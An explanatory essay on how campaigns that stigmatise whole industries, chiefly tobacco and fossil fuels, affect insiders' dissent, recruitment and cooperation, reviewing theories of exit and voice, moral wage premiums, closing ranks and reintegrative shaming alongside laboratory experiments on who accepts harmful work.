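# How stigmatising campaigns affect people who work in condemned industries

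## What a stigmatising campaign is

A stigmatising campaign is an organised effort to make a firm, an industry or a profession morally disreputable, not just to criticise particular things it has done. Anti-smoking groups have run such campaigns against cigarette makers, and climate groups have run them against coal, oil and gas companies. Arms manufacturers, casinos, nuclear utilities and firms with business in apartheid South Africa have also been targets. Campaigners mostly want outsiders to act, for example by passing a law or selling shares. But people who work in the industry also hear the condemnation, which raises the question of whether these insiders, from junior staff to executives, become critics themselves, leave, or defend the industry.

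People may respond to a stigmatising campaign in different ways. A chemist at a cigarette company may decide that the critics are right and take what she knows to a regulator. A graduate may choose another employer. Or staff may close ranks, meaning that they feel insulted by strangers, grow more loyal and lose patience with colleagues who raise doubts. If a campaign meant to encourage dissent has this effect instead, it makes the industry harder to change from inside. Critics of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the same uncertainty when they decide whether to attack a company's particular decisions or the work itself.

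### Stigma, reputation and single acts

*A General Theory of Organizational Stigma* (Devers, Dewett and colleagues, 2009) defines an organisational stigma as a label that leads some group of people to see an organisation as having a "fundamental, deep-seated flaw". The flaw discredits the organisation and "deindividuates" it, meaning that observers stop seeing a distinct firm and treat it as an example of a bad type. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "stigma" often means any kind of bad press.

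Stigma differs from a bad reputation, which is a low estimate of how well a particular firm is likely to perform. A carmaker known for unreliable engines can repair its reputation by building better ones, but a stigmatised firm cannot escape stigma by doing its work well, because people object to the work itself. Stigma also involves feeling, typically disgust or fear, which a bad reputation does not require. It is worse than a lack of legitimacy, since people may not yet see a new company as a proper business but still think no ill of it.

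Devers and colleagues describe how criticism of a single act can grow into stigma. An observer first sees an organisation violate deeply held norms. If the act looks severe and the organisation could have avoided it, she starts to treat it as evidence of what the organisation is like. She concludes that its values conflict with hers in general, which Devers and colleagues call "generalized value incongruence", and so expects more such acts. One dramatic event can be enough (their example is the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989), as can a series of smaller ones. The observer then labels the organisation, emphasises its faults and reinterprets its past in the worst light. Spreading the label through the rest of her group is a further step, which often fails.

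The difference matters a great deal to employees. A complaint that an oil company skimped on tanker maintenance is about particular decisions and the people who made them, so a company geologist who had no part in those decisions can fully agree with it. But a claim that oil companies are rotten also criticises the geologist, as someone who works for one.

The usual terms for this contrast, event stigma and core stigma, come from the management scholar Bryant Hudson. According to *Stigma beyond levels* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), he uses the first for stigma that follows from "discrete, anomalous, episodic events" such as an industrial accident, and the second for stigma that concerns an organisation's central attributes: "who it is, what it does, and whom it serves". The oil spill gave Exxon an event stigma, while the climate movement is trying to give the whole industry a core stigma.

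Companies can often shed an event stigma by cutting off the part that caused it. Devers and colleagues mention Lehman Brothers and other financial firms that closed their subprime lending units in 2007 to escape the stigma of the mortgage collapse. They add that individuals cannot do this, because a person cannot disown a part of himself. Shedding the stigma this way is a problem for staff, because the part a company cuts off usually employs some of them. A company with a core stigma could remove it only by giving up the business itself, so management and staff are in the same position.

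Core stigma also does not have to be universal. Labour activists treated Wal-Mart as evil in the early 2000s while many customers and financial analysts praised it. Devers and colleagues take this to be the normal case for organisations, where a label that holds within one group may mean little in another. How condemned an insider feels should therefore depend a good deal on the opinions of the people around her.

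Sociologists use the term "dirty work" for work that other people regard as tainted, whether physically (handling refuse or corpses), socially (serving others) or morally (doing something sinful or dubious). According to Zhang and colleagues, the stigma attaches to workers as soon as they take up the job. A stigmatising campaign can be seen as an attempt to add moral taint to jobs that used to be respectable. Researchers have tended to study the stigma of companies and the stigma of workers separately. Zhang and colleagues sorted 239 articles on stigma and found 138 about individuals, 52 about occupations, 25 about organisations and 24 about industries or market categories. The articles mostly cited work at their own level. There is therefore a fair amount of research on how condemned firms manage their image and on how people in tainted jobs keep their self-respect, but rather less on how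 a firm's stigma affects its workers.

### The tobacco campaign

The anti-smoking movement developed the most explicit version of the strategy and called it denormalisation. Mahood (2004) explained it in *Tobacco Industry Denormalization*, on behalf of Canada's Non-Smokers' Rights Association, which he directed. Its aim is to show the public that the tobacco industry is not a normal or legitimate business. Mahood insisted that this is different from making smoking unfashionable. He wanted attention on the executives who planned the marketing, and thought governments preferred to lecture teenagers because this avoided a fight with the companies.

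Mahood attacked the industry's standing for a political reason. Cigarette makers had long argued that they were legal firms selling a legal product and deserved the same treatment as anyone else, and he believed this argument was blocking new laws. He used harsh language, quoting an American law professor who compared the industry's structure to the Mafia's and a head of the World Health Organization who compared its role in disease to the mosquito's role in malaria. He was addressing the public and its legislators, and any effect on the industry's employees was a by-product.

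Such a campaign can last decades. *Discursive Struggles and Contested Stigma Extensions* (Aranda, Vaara and colleagues, 2024) examines the American tobacco industry from 1980 to 2016. The researchers collected 11,007 articles from five newspapers, used a statistical model to sort them into 50 topics, and then read and coded 367 of the most representative by hand. They found three stages, each adding a new charge to the previous ones.

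From 1980 to 1992 the argument was about harm. Health scientists and the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health spokesman, publicised evidence that smoking kills smokers and endangers the people around them. Flight attendants described working in smoke-filled cabins. The industry replied that the science was uncertain, though by 1992 its trade body, the Tobacco Institute, was saying it recognised the risks of smoking.

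The second stage, from 1993 to 2010, was about responsibility, and the target moved from the cigarette to the company. Internal documents that came out in court and in Congress suggested that companies had known for decades that nicotine was addictive. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, said that its officials had lied about the dangers and destroyed compromising papers. The company's lawyers called him a "shoplifter, spouse abuser and chronic liar". In 1998 the largest manufacturers signed a settlement with 46 states. Coverage peaked around then and again around 2005, when the subject had become smoking bans and taxes. By this point even some tobacco growers, former industry allies, were encouraging others to switch crops.

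From 2011 to 2016, the argument over cigarettes was about norms. Critics could now point to falling smoking rates and describe cigarettes as something people were giving up. Tobacco companies often declined to comment and concentrated on selected disputes, such as a lawsuit over graphic warning labels.

The stages have consecutive dates, but their arguments overlapped. Smokers were suing well before 1993, and both sides used some of the same tactics throughout. The Surgeon General's first famous report on smoking dates from 1964, but the first stage starts later, partly because digital newspaper archives were thin before 1980. Aranda and colleagues also describe the stigma at every stage as partial and contested. They rely on press coverage, which they say cannot establish motives or causes. It is a good record of what the public was hearing about the industry, but learning what insiders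 thought of it requires other sources, such as the internal papers that show how Philip Morris responded.

### The fossil fuel campaign

In 2012 the climate group 350.org began asking universities, churches and pension funds to stop buying shares in fossil fuel companies and to sell what they held within five years. In *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, a University of Oxford report with funding from the environmental charity WWF-UK, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) largely accepted the objection that somebody else would buy the shares. They reported that after three decades of campaigning against tobacco, only about 80 funds, out of probably 1,000 or more, had substantially divested from it. Those funds had withdrawn about $5 billion from an industry worth $500 billion.

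The authors nevertheless expected the campaign to hurt the industry by stigmatising it. They called stigmatisation the most far-reaching threat to the industry and thought the direct effects of share sales "pale in comparison". They wrote that a stigmatised company's image scares away suppliers, subcontractors, customers and "potential employees". They did not expect this to put the industry out of business, since firms find ways to dilute a stigma, as Philip Morris had done by moving into food.

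The phrase about potential employees is the relevant part here, but the report gives little evidence for it. The footnote cites a study of public disapproval in the global arms industry, and the report offers no figures on applications, pay or resignations at any company. The claim about fossil fuels was a prediction based on what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the outside view, which means looking at how comparable past cases turned out and expecting something similar. The cases used were nine earlier divestment campaigns, including those over tobacco, alcohol, arms and South Africa. The report acknowledges that nine is a small number for this method and that the campaigns differed in important ways.

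Their record of the nine campaigns' outcomes is also patchy. Ansar and colleagues say that almost every campaign succeeded in getting restrictive legislation, but their own table lists laws or taxes for only four of the nine, gives no information on indirect effects for another four, and doesn't cover hiring. One assessment they quote suggests that outside pressure may have made white South Africans more determined to keep apartheid, which, if true, would be an example of closing ranks on a national scale. The Oxford report is therefore a reasonable source for the idea that stigma can matter more than lost investment, but it is weak evidence that stigma keeps recruits away. Only hiring records can settle whether it has done so in the oil industry.

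### Dissent, recruitment and cooperation

The question of whether insiders turn against the industry is too vague to test, so it helps to split it into three outcomes. Dissent means raising a concern internally, criticising the employer in public, or blowing the whistle as Wigand did. Recruitment covers who joins and who stays, including the number and quality of applications, the pay needed to attract people, and departures. Cooperation means dealing constructively with outsiders who want to check or change what the organisation does, chiefly regulators, critics and independent researchers.

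A stigmatising campaign can have different effects on a company's staffing, on dissent within it, and on its employees' willingness to talk to regulators. If a campaign persuades the tenth of the staff who are most troubled by the company's work to resign, campaigners may count that as a success. But the company has also lost the people most likely to object, and those who remain may be less inclined to talk to a regulator. Resignations could also strengthen dissent, if managers who are losing staff start to listen to the ones they still have.

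Some outcomes are also easier to observe than others. Resignations and salaries are recorded, but objections in meetings usually are not, and an employee who quietly decides against answering a researcher's email leaves no trace. A study conducted from outside an organisation may therefore find no dissent even where it exists.

### Separating condemnation from what comes with it

The main difficulty in studying this subject is that public condemnation usually comes with lawsuits, new laws, falling prices and new facts about harm. Any one of these could change how staff behave even if nobody thought less of them.

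The fossil fuel divestment campaign is one example of a stigmatising campaign. *Voice Through Divestment* (Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, 2023) reports that the number of institutions with a divestment pledge rose from 181 in 2014 to 1,559 in 2023. It examines Ireland, where parliament voted in January 2017 to make the state investment fund sell its fossil fuel shares and passed the final act in July 2018. The fund's holdings came to about €72 million. Yet the 40 American companies with the largest coal, oil and gas reserves lost roughly $31 billion in value in the week around the first date and $21 billion in the week around the second, beyond what general market movements would predict. The fund owned shares in only 16 of them. After the second announcement, shares in other heavy emitters also fell, including those in industries such as cement that nobody was divesting from.

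Becht and colleagues conclude that investors took the pledge as a sign of stricter climate policy to come. Ireland later committed to net-zero emissions and to ending new exploration licences. This fits the Oxford prediction that stigma would matter more than the sale of shares, but it makes the effect on staff harder to judge. A young engineer who saw the same news could avoid oil because she expected the industry to shrink, without any moral objection to it. The price of crude also fell from above $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016, as the pledges multiplied, and companies that are laying people off look unattractive to graduates whether or not they are stigmatised.

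Tobacco has a different version of the same problem. In the 1990s, employees of cigarette companies faced growing public contempt while also learning from the newspapers what their employers had known. Someone who resigned in 1996 might have been ashamed of what the neighbours thought, or might have just read the documents. The lawsuits also gave everyone who stayed a reason to say as little as possible, so their silence towards critics was not necessarily a sign of loyalty. Causation can also run the other way. Wigand's disclosures helped turn the public against the industry, so it is misleading to count him simply as an insider who spoke out because of public condemnation.

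There are imperfect ways around this problem. An experimenter can describe the same job at the same pay to different people and vary only how objectionable it sounds. This isolates the moral element but is less realistic. Internal company papers can show the reasons staff gave at the time. Because stigma differs between social groups, researchers can also compare people within one company. Two employees face the same lawsuits and the same oil price, but one may have friends who despise the industry while the other lives in a town that depends on it. If condemnation itself has an effect, the two should behave differently.

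## Theories of how condemned workers respond

An employee whose friends despise her industry might resign, object at work, hold out for more money, or decide that her friends are ill-informed. Economists, management scholars, social psychologists and criminologists have different theories about which she will do. More than one theory can hold within the same company, but the theories lead to different predictions about dissent, recruitment and cooperation.

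### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman published the best-known of these theories in 1970, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Hirschman thought that economists had concentrated on exit and political scientists on voice, so neither group had studied closely how the two affect each other.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman gave the example of a state school in decline. The parents who care most about education are the most likely to complain, but they are also often the first to move their children to a private school. The school then loses its most useful critics and gets worse. A condemned company could lose its internal critics in the same way, while applicants with similar doubts stay away. Managers would then hear fewer objections, and regulators would get fewer frank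 answers.

The threat of exit can also strengthen an engineer's voice, if she could really leave and her departure would hurt the company. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats this as a game in which an organisation's leaders can prevent departures by changing policy. Voice, meaning members' capacity to help set policy, requires some sacrifice from them but gives them a share of the gain from avoiding exit.

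Suppose that losing a research team would cost a company $5 million, and that dropping the project the team objects to would cost $2 million. The company would be $3 million better off dropping the project, so the team can bargain by threatening to resign. But if dropping the project would cost $8 million, the company would do better to let the team resign, and the threat would achieve nothing. Staff should therefore have more success objecting to particular conduct than to the whole business. A cigarette company might withdraw an advertisement to keep its chemists, but it won't stop selling cigarettes.

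Hirschman also argues that loyal members put off leaving and, while they stay, have a reason to try to improve things. Loyalty could therefore increase dissent, the opposite of what the closing-ranks theories predict.

In a later essay Hirschman decided that he had underrated voice. He had assumed that exit generally involved no sacrifice, except for loyal members, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. He now described situations in which the demands of voice become a benefit. His assumption about exit was never very realistic for employees, who give up a salary, colleagues and sometimes a pension when they leave. A campaign could make speaking out easier or harder for them, since the public may admire an employee who does so but her colleagues may stop talking to her.

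An encyclopedia entry on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* also objects that dissatisfied people may do nothing at all. This seems likely when an employee has serious doubts but also has a mortgage and no other job offer, and the records will then show her as a contented employee.

### The wage model

A manager can also keep the unhappy engineer by paying her more, in which case her threat to leave gets her a rise and the policy stays as it was. Economists have a simple model of this. Let *w* be the pay for the condemned job and *v* the pay in the worker's next best job. Let *m* be her moral and social cost of doing the work, expressed in money. She accepts the job if

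*w* − *v* ≥ *m*.

The moral part of *m* is the worker's own discomfort at doing something she thinks is wrong. The social part comes from other people, such as friends who argue with her about her job at dinner. The moral wage premium is the extra pay the company has to offer because of *m*.

A stigmatising campaign raises *m*, the extra pay a person needs to accept the work, by more for some people than for others. Suppose an oil company pays two engineers, Anna and Beth, £70,000 each, and both could earn £60,000 elsewhere. Anna's *m* is £2,000 and Beth's is £7,000, so both stay for the extra £10,000. A campaign then raises Anna's *m* to £3,000 and Beth's to £12,000. Anna still stays, but Beth leaves unless the company pays her another £2,000. If the company gives both of them the rise, Anna earns £9,000 more than it would take to keep her, compared with £8,000 before the campaign. Anna,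 who minds the work less than Beth, therefore has more to lose than before by annoying her employer.

A campaign's effect on pay depends on how many suitable people a company can choose from. If an oil company needs 50 accountants, and 600 of the 1,000 in the area have no objection to oil, a campaign can put off the other 400 without raising salaries, because the company can hire from the 600. Normal salaries are therefore poor evidence that a campaign has had no effect. Pay should rise first in jobs that few people can do, where the company has to hire some of the people who object.

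The effect also depends on which part of *m* the campaign raises. Evidence of harm raises the moral part, while ridicule mostly raises the social part. Someone who resigns because her friends joke about her job might not have reported a safety problem. Ridicule removes potential dissenters if the people who care about their reputation are also the most conscientious. Otherwise, it may remove people who want to be liked and leave some stubborn objectors behind. A worker with a high *m* may stay anyway because *v* is low, meaning she has no good alternative. She is unhappy with the work but can't credibly threaten to leave.

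In a hypothetical company of 100 staff, 20 are conscientious, meaning that they might object to harmful conduct, and the other 80 never object. Condemnation drives out 10 of the conscientious staff and 5 of the others. The company now has 85 staff, and the conscientious share has fallen from 20% to about 12%. If 10% of the conscientious staff spoke up before the campaign, the company had two dissenters. The campaign must double that rate to 20% among the ten who remain just to keep the number of dissenters the same.

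If a fraction *s* of the conscientious staff remains, the rate at which they speak up has to rise from *p* to *p*/*s* to keep the number speaking up the same. Starting from 10%, the rate has to reach 12.5% if 16 of the 20 stay, and 100% if only two stay.

This illustration may understate the campaign's harm. It assumes that a random half of the conscientious workers leave, but Hirschman's school example suggests that the two who were already complaining would leave first. The company may also fill its 15 vacancies with people who have no objection to the work, which would reduce the conscientious share to 10%.

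On the other hand, this count includes only voices inside the company. Some of the ten dissenters who left may talk to journalists or regulators, and managers who have just lost 15 people may take the remaining two dissenters more seriously. The sorting step is the easiest to check, and economists have tested it in the laboratory by offering people money to do objectionable tasks. The net effect depends on how much more the stayers speak up, which is harder to measure.

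### Closing ranks

In the wage model, a campaign increases the burden of condemned work. Research on "dirty work" suggests that the burden could also fall for people who stay, because they come to see the work differently.

Ashforth and Kreiner, in *How can you do it?* (1999), started with a puzzle. One would expect people in stigmatised occupations to struggle to think well of themselves, but research mostly found that they did not. Their explanation is that stigma fosters a strong culture within the occupation or workgroup. This culture gives workers several ways to defend themselves, which are easy to imagine in the case of an oil engineer:

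- **Reframing** gives the work a better meaning. She says that her job is to keep hospitals warm.
- **Recalibrating** changes the standard of judgement. She looks at the number of leaks per well, and not at the emissions from burning the oil.
- **Refocusing** moves attention to parts of the job that nobody minds, such as the geology.
- **Selective comparison** sets the group beside people who look worse. She points out that coal is dirtier.
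- **Discounting** gives outsiders' opinions less weight. She says that her critics have never seen a rig and drove to the protest.

Some of these defences may be good arguments, since hospitals do need heating. But once a group relies on them to feel all right about its work, a colleague who expresses doubts threatens that reassurance. The theory therefore implies that workers will dissent less, tolerate dissent less, and cooperate less with regulators and independent researchers, who are also outsiders. Recruitment could rise or fall, because a strong culture helps to keep existing workers but does nothing to attract graduates who have never been part of it.

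The evidence for this theory has an important weakness. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers on stigmatised occupations rely almost exclusively on observation, interviews and archives. These methods are good for learning how workers talk about their jobs, but less good for showing that stigma made them talk that way, because the researcher meets only the people who stayed. If a company is full of proud oil engineers, criticism may have made everyone prouder, or it may have made the doubters resign.

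Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which people distanced themselves from stigmatised others to avoid being tainted, so a shared stigma can divide a workforce as well as unite it. An employee could distance herself by moving to the company's solar division, or by telling friends that she has nothing to do with drilling.

*Identity Dynamics in Occupational Dirty Work* (Kreiner, Ashforth and Sluss, 2006) extends the theory beyond the most intensely stigmatised occupations. This matters here because an oil geologist or a weapons engineer usually belongs to a respected profession, unlike many people in the classic dirty jobs. The paper also draws on system justification theory, the idea that people tend to see the existing social order as fair even when it ranks them low. If that applies to condemned workers, some will partly agree with the public's opinion of their job, and a group can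 look united while many of its members have private doubts.

Social psychologists studying prejudice have a more precise account of why rejection might bring a group together. Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey (1999), in *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans*, call it the rejection-identification model. In this model, people who come to see prejudice against their group as widespread and lasting feel rejected, which harms their well-being. Because they cannot expect acceptance from the dominant group, they look for it in their own and identify with it more strongly, which repairs some of the harm. They also become more hostile to the dominant group.

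Branscombe and colleagues tested the model with questionnaires from 139 African Americans. The researchers described ten ambiguous events, such as a waiter serving someone last or an estate agent showing a buyer houses only in Black areas, and asked how likely it was that each was due to racial prejudice. The average answer was 62%. Other questions covered past discrimination, attachment to the ethnic group, hostility towards Whites and well-being. A statistical model with the predicted links fitted the answers well. People who saw more prejudice identified more with their group, and those who identified more had higher well-being. But this only partly made up for the harm, so the overall relationship between perceived prejudice and well-being was still negative.

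Expecting prejudice in the ten events had a simple correlation of 0.43 with hostility towards Whites but only 0.09 with group identification. Past experience of discrimination had a correlation of 0.43 with hostility and 0.26 with identification. Both measures of rejection were therefore more strongly linked to hostility than to identification in this sample. If the same were true of condemned workers, we could more confidently predict that they would resent their critics than that they would grow fonder of their employer.

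The survey was taken at one time, so it cannot prove whether perceived prejudice or group identification came first. Branscombe and colleagues tested whether strong identification leads people to see more prejudice and found no significant effect. They also cite an experiment in which leading people with body piercings to expect more discrimination increased their identification with others who had piercings.

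These findings may not apply to employees, because the study concerned an ethnic group, which people cannot leave, while an engineer can resign. Branscombe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with artificial groups, in which members of low-status groups identified with them more strongly when they saw no way of moving up on their own. Bourguignon, Seron and colleagues later tested the model on African immigrants and on women, which doesn't show whether it holds for occupations either. The piercing experiment is somewhat closer, since people can take a piercing out, but they don't depend on it for their income. A reasonable guess is that employees who would struggle to find other work, such as those with very specialised skills or those in a town with one large employer, will identify most strongly with the group because they need it more.

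The targets also have to think that the rejection is unfair. Branscombe and colleagues checked this beforehand with 34 other African Americans, who rated the ten events as clearly illegitimate if prejudice was the cause. They contrast this with a study in which overweight women blamed their weight when an attractive man turned them down but felt worse anyway, apparently because they thought weight was a legitimate reason. Racial prejudice is unjust whatever its targets think of it, whereas criticism of an industry may be correct. A cigarette company chemist who has read the internal research may conclude that the critics have a point, while a colleague in accounts who hears the same insult may not. The theory therefore predicts that workers will close ranks less when a campaign has persuaded them that its facts are right.

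How widespread the criticism is may also matter. In another experiment that Branscombe and colleagues mention, people responded as individuals when the discrimination came from isolated persons, and more as a group when it came from many. Bourguignon and colleagues found lower self-esteem in people who perceived discrimination against themselves, but higher self-esteem in those who perceived it against their group. They suggest that the latter feel less alone. A campaign that condemns everyone who works in an industry could give them the same comfort.

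### Reintegrative shaming

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite also thinks that shaming can backfire, but that this depends on how people do it. Reintegrative shaming condemns a particular act but treats the person who did it as a good person, and it ends with some sign that the community accepts them again. Stigmatising shaming condemns the whole person and offers no way back into the community.

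People respond differently to each kind of shaming. Someone who is shown both disapproval and respect can admit that the act was wrong without having to think of herself as a wicked person. She can then make amends and keep her place among people who disapprove of the act. Someone the community has rejected has nothing to gain from its approval. Braithwaite (1993) writes that stigmatisation makes criminal subcultures more attractive to outcasts, and that these subcultures help make "the unthinkable thinkable".

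Braithwaite did not always think that this applied to business. In *The family model of the criminal process* (Braithwaite, 1989), a chapter of *Crime, Shame and Reintegration*, he recalls an argument that he and his colleagues made in earlier work on corporate crime. A young thief whom everyone calls a criminal may come to see himself as one, but corporate offenders are likely to see themselves as "unfairly maligned pillars of respectability" whatever anyone calls them, so stigma did not carry the same risk. Even if that is how executives see themselves, stigma could still cause a problem, because the rejection-identification model predicts that people who feel unfairly maligned will identify more strongly with their group. On his website, Braithwaite now says that societies need to make environmental crime shameful without creating "business subcultures of resistance" to regulation.

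John Braithwaite and three colleagues, including Valerie Braithwaite, revised the theory of reintegrative shaming in 2001. Forsyth and Valerie Braithwaite (2020) explain in *From reintegrative shaming to restorative institutional hybridity* that the original theory placed reintegration and stigmatisation at opposite ends of one scale, but research then showed that people can experience both at once, or either alone. Dropping the insults is therefore not enough to make criticism reintegrative. Critics also have to show what would restore someone's good standing.

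The revision also separates shaming, which other people do, from shame, which the target feels. In a study of people who had been arrested, the criminologist Nathan Harris found that shame took three forms. Some people felt guilty about what they had done. Some felt embarrassed and exposed, without necessarily accepting the judgement. Others had what Harris called unresolved shame, which they denied or avoided. This last group was less convinced that the offence was wrong and more likely to blame others and get angry with them. A campaigner could easily mistake this anger for a lack of shame and criticise them more harshly.

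Forsyth and Braithwaite list three conditions for disapproval to work: the offender must respect the people who disapprove, agree that the act was harmful, and experience the shaming as more reintegrative than stigmatising. Many stigmatising campaigns would fail all three, because the critics are strangers, employees often dispute the harm, and campaigners tell them that decent people wouldn't work there. The same criticism might work better if it came from a former colleague or a professional society.

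They also expect staff to be harder for critics to influence in organisations that are hierarchical, encourage competition and reward individuals separately. In their view, staff there are more likely to develop "narcissistic pride", a sense of superiority that cuts people off from others. People with this kind of pride find any disapproval threatening, however politely critics express it.

Some evidence from white-collar offenders supports the theory. Harris (2007), in *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism*, surveyed 652 tax offenders about how the authorities had treated them and found results consistent with its predictions. But unlike tax offenders, most people in a condemned industry have broken no rule, and no official can close a case against them and declare them forgiven. Researchers have also tested the theory in nursing-home inspections, which are closer to ordinary working life but still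 concern particular faults that a manager can correct.

The theory is less useful to a campaigner who objects to an industry's whole business. Condemning an act while respecting the person is fairly easy when the act is hiding a safety report, but much harder when it is the person's daily work. The campaigner could still offer a way back, for example by welcoming former employees and treating those who give evidence as allies, but an insider who wants to keep her job may see little difference between this and stigma. Where critics can separate conduct from people, the theory predicts that respectful criticism will produce more dissent and cooperation than contempt, even if the factual charges are the same.

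### Telling the theories apart

Several of these theories predict that a condemned company will become quieter and more loyal, so finding such a company does not show which theory is right. The best way to tell them apart is to follow the same people over time. If the doubters leave while everyone else keeps the same opinions, the cause is sorting. If people who had doubts before the campaign lose them during it, they are closing ranks. The difference matters because better protection for dissenters might persuade doubters to stay, but it would do little for staff who have stopped doubting.

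| Theory | Dissent | Recruitment | Cooperation | Observation that would support it over its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit weakens voice | Falls | Doubters leave first and similar applicants stay away | Falls | Staff who had already objected resign sooner than equally employable colleagues |
| Threat of exit strengthens voice | Rises where staff are hard to replace | Departures slow once managers give way | Rises if staff demand it | Managers change policy, and not just pay, when scarce staff threaten to leave |
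| Wage model | Falls unless stayers speak up more | Pay rises for scarce skills, and new staff mind the work less | Probably falls | The mix of staff changes, but individual stayers' opinions do not |
| Closing ranks | Falls | Insiders stay longer, with no clear effect on applicants | Falls | The same people become more loyal after an attack, especially if they have few other job options |
| Reintegrative shaming | Rises after respectful criticism and falls after contempt | No clear prediction | Rises after respectful criticism and falls after contempt | Identical charges get different responses depending on how critics treat the people involved |

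## Experiments on who accepts condemned work and who listens to criticism

The wage model predicts that a condemned employer has to pay more than others and ends up with the staff who mind the work least. Ordinary pay data can't provide a clean test, because a job at a cigarette company differs from a job at a coffee company in many ways besides its reputation. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) ran small labour markets in a laboratory in Zurich, where they could make the work harmful in some markets and harmless in others while keeping the rest of the job the same.

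### A market for bad advice

In 2017 the researchers recruited 240 people from the volunteer pool of two Zurich universities. They first measured how much each person minded doing wrong. Participants said which number they would report to someone else for each possible roll of a die. They earned 5 Swiss francs plus the number they reported (a franc is worth about a dollar), so lying about a low roll could earn them up to 5 francs more. But if the other person believed a lie, that person earned nothing, and a donation to the UN children's agency UNICEF shrank by the cost of treating one child for malaria.

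Schneider and colleagues put 66 people (27.5%) in a low-concern group because these people lied at least once to earn more and never told a lie that reduced their earnings. The other 174 formed the high-concern group, and 161 of them never lied.

Participants then competed for work as advisers. Each adviser wrote a recommendation for a client, whom the researchers recruited later on campus. The client had to pick one of ten options without knowing what any of them did. Nine options earned the client a franc and paid for one child's malaria treatment. The tenth earned the client nothing and took a treatment away. In the harmless markets, advisers recommended one of the nine good options. This made little difference because a client choosing at random would probably have picked a good one anyway. In the harmful markets, advisers had to recommend the bad option and write that it "will save the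 highest number of children". Clients followed the advice 84% of the time.

Each market had six workers and six simulated employers, and an auction set the wage:

1. Each worker decided whether to take part. Those who did named the lowest wage they would accept for one piece of advice, and the lowest for a second piece.
2. To stand in for effort, the researchers charged workers 2.50 francs for the first piece of advice and 5.50 for the second.
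3. A computer ranked the workers' requests from the cheapest up and the employers' offers from the highest down, and filled jobs until the next request was higher than the next offer.
4. Every worker with a job earned the same market wage. All six then saw one another's photographs, jobs and earnings, and the next of 15 rounds began.

If people had cared only about money, each would have written one piece of advice per round for no more than 2.90 francs. Wages in the harmless markets settled close to that. Wages in the harmful markets averaged 2.58 francs more, so the bad advice paid nearly double. The gap grew over the 15 rounds, even though people who refused the work could see others getting paid well for it.

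The two groups also behaved differently, but only when the work was harmful. Low-concern participants requested a wage 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the high-concern group. About a fifth of the high-concern group never applied. In a typical round, 76% of low-concern participants and 50% of high-concern participants had a job. In the harmless markets, almost everyone applied, the groups asked for nearly the same wage, and neither group was significantly more likely to get work.

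This is good evidence that sorting happens, but the size of the wage gap depends partly on how the researchers designed the market. When some workers dropped out, employers had to buy second pieces of advice from the rest, which cost a worker more than twice as much to supply as the first. So the wage could rise steeply even for people with no moral objection. The test of moral concern also closely resembled the job, since both involved lying for money at UNICEF's expense. A broader measure of conscience might be worse at predicting who takes a job at a weapons company, where few jobs depend on lying.

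A registry entry by Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020), also titled *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, dates from three years after the laboratory sessions, so it can't show what they had planned to test. They did register their hypotheses before a follow-up experiment in 2023, which gives better evidence on why people refuse such work.

### Clean hands or less harm

People who turned down the UNICEF job might have wanted to protect the donation, because an employer who couldn't fill a post sent no bad advice. They might instead have objected to writing the lie themselves, whatever happened to the donation. Schneider and colleagues separated these motives by designing a job in which refusing could not reduce the harm.

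The researchers recruited 354 people and based the harmful job on guns. Workers had to select a false statement, that gun violence is an uncommon cause of death among American minors, which the researchers would show to people in the United States. They also had to move money from a donation to Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, to one for the National Rifle Association, which campaigns for looser ones. A worker could move either 0.60 or 0.40 francs, but choosing the smaller amount cost her 0.20 francs of her own money.

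Every market filled exactly four of these jobs per round. If the human workers refused or asked for more than 15 francs, simulated workers took the jobs and always moved the larger amount. A participant who cared only about the outcome therefore had no reason to refuse a job, since she could do some good by taking it and moving less money.

In other markets the job was beneficial. Workers selected the true statement and moved money in the opposite direction, and they could pay 0.20 francs to move 0.60 francs instead of 0.40. The harmful and beneficial jobs therefore offered the same opportunity to improve the result at the same price, so a person who cared only about results should have found them equally attractive. Another set of markets used a job with no moral content.

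Participants did not find the harmful and beneficial jobs equally attractive. The harmful job paid 0.55 francs more on average, and in the last five rounds its wage was still 1.59 times that of the beneficial job. High-concern participants applied for the harmful job 79% of the time, compared with 97% for low-concern participants. The low-concern group was about 21 percentage points more likely to get it. Neither group was significantly more likely to end up in the beneficial job. One participant gave up substantial earnings and left the session, knowing that this would not change the donations.

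Many people, then, will pay to avoid doing harm themselves, even when this does nothing to prevent it. The experiments don't show how much of this is private discomfort and how much is concern about what others think. Participants saw one another's photographs, but the researchers estimated that each participant in the UNICEF experiment had about a 95% chance of not knowing anyone else in the market. Disapproval from friends and family might have a much larger effect than being seen by five strangers.

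Campaigners who want to make recruitment harder don't have to persuade a graduate that turning down an oil company will reduce emissions, because she may turn it down anyway. But if they want to reduce harm, they have to consider who takes the job instead.

The gun experiment gives a rough idea of how much more harm might result from losing conscientious staff. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs, high-concern workers paid for the better outcome 40% of the time and low-concern workers 16% of the time. Suppose an employer will fill all 100 of its harmful jobs. At those rates, the gun lobby would receive 52 francs if high-concern workers took the jobs, and 56.80 francs, about 9% more, if they refused and low-concern workers replaced them.

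Refusals are more useful when the employer can't find replacements. In the UNICEF experiment, some clients received no bad advice because nobody would write it. Refusing could therefore reduce harm in a job that few people can do, but slightly increase it in one that is easy to fill.

The finding is also relevant to the common argument that conscientious people should join a bad industry to improve it. Participants in the gun experiment knew that they could limit the damage if they took the harmful job, and that a simulated worker would not. The high-concern group still applied less often. If people outside the laboratory act the same way, a campaign that makes an industry look worse will put off potential reformers along with everyone else who has scruples.

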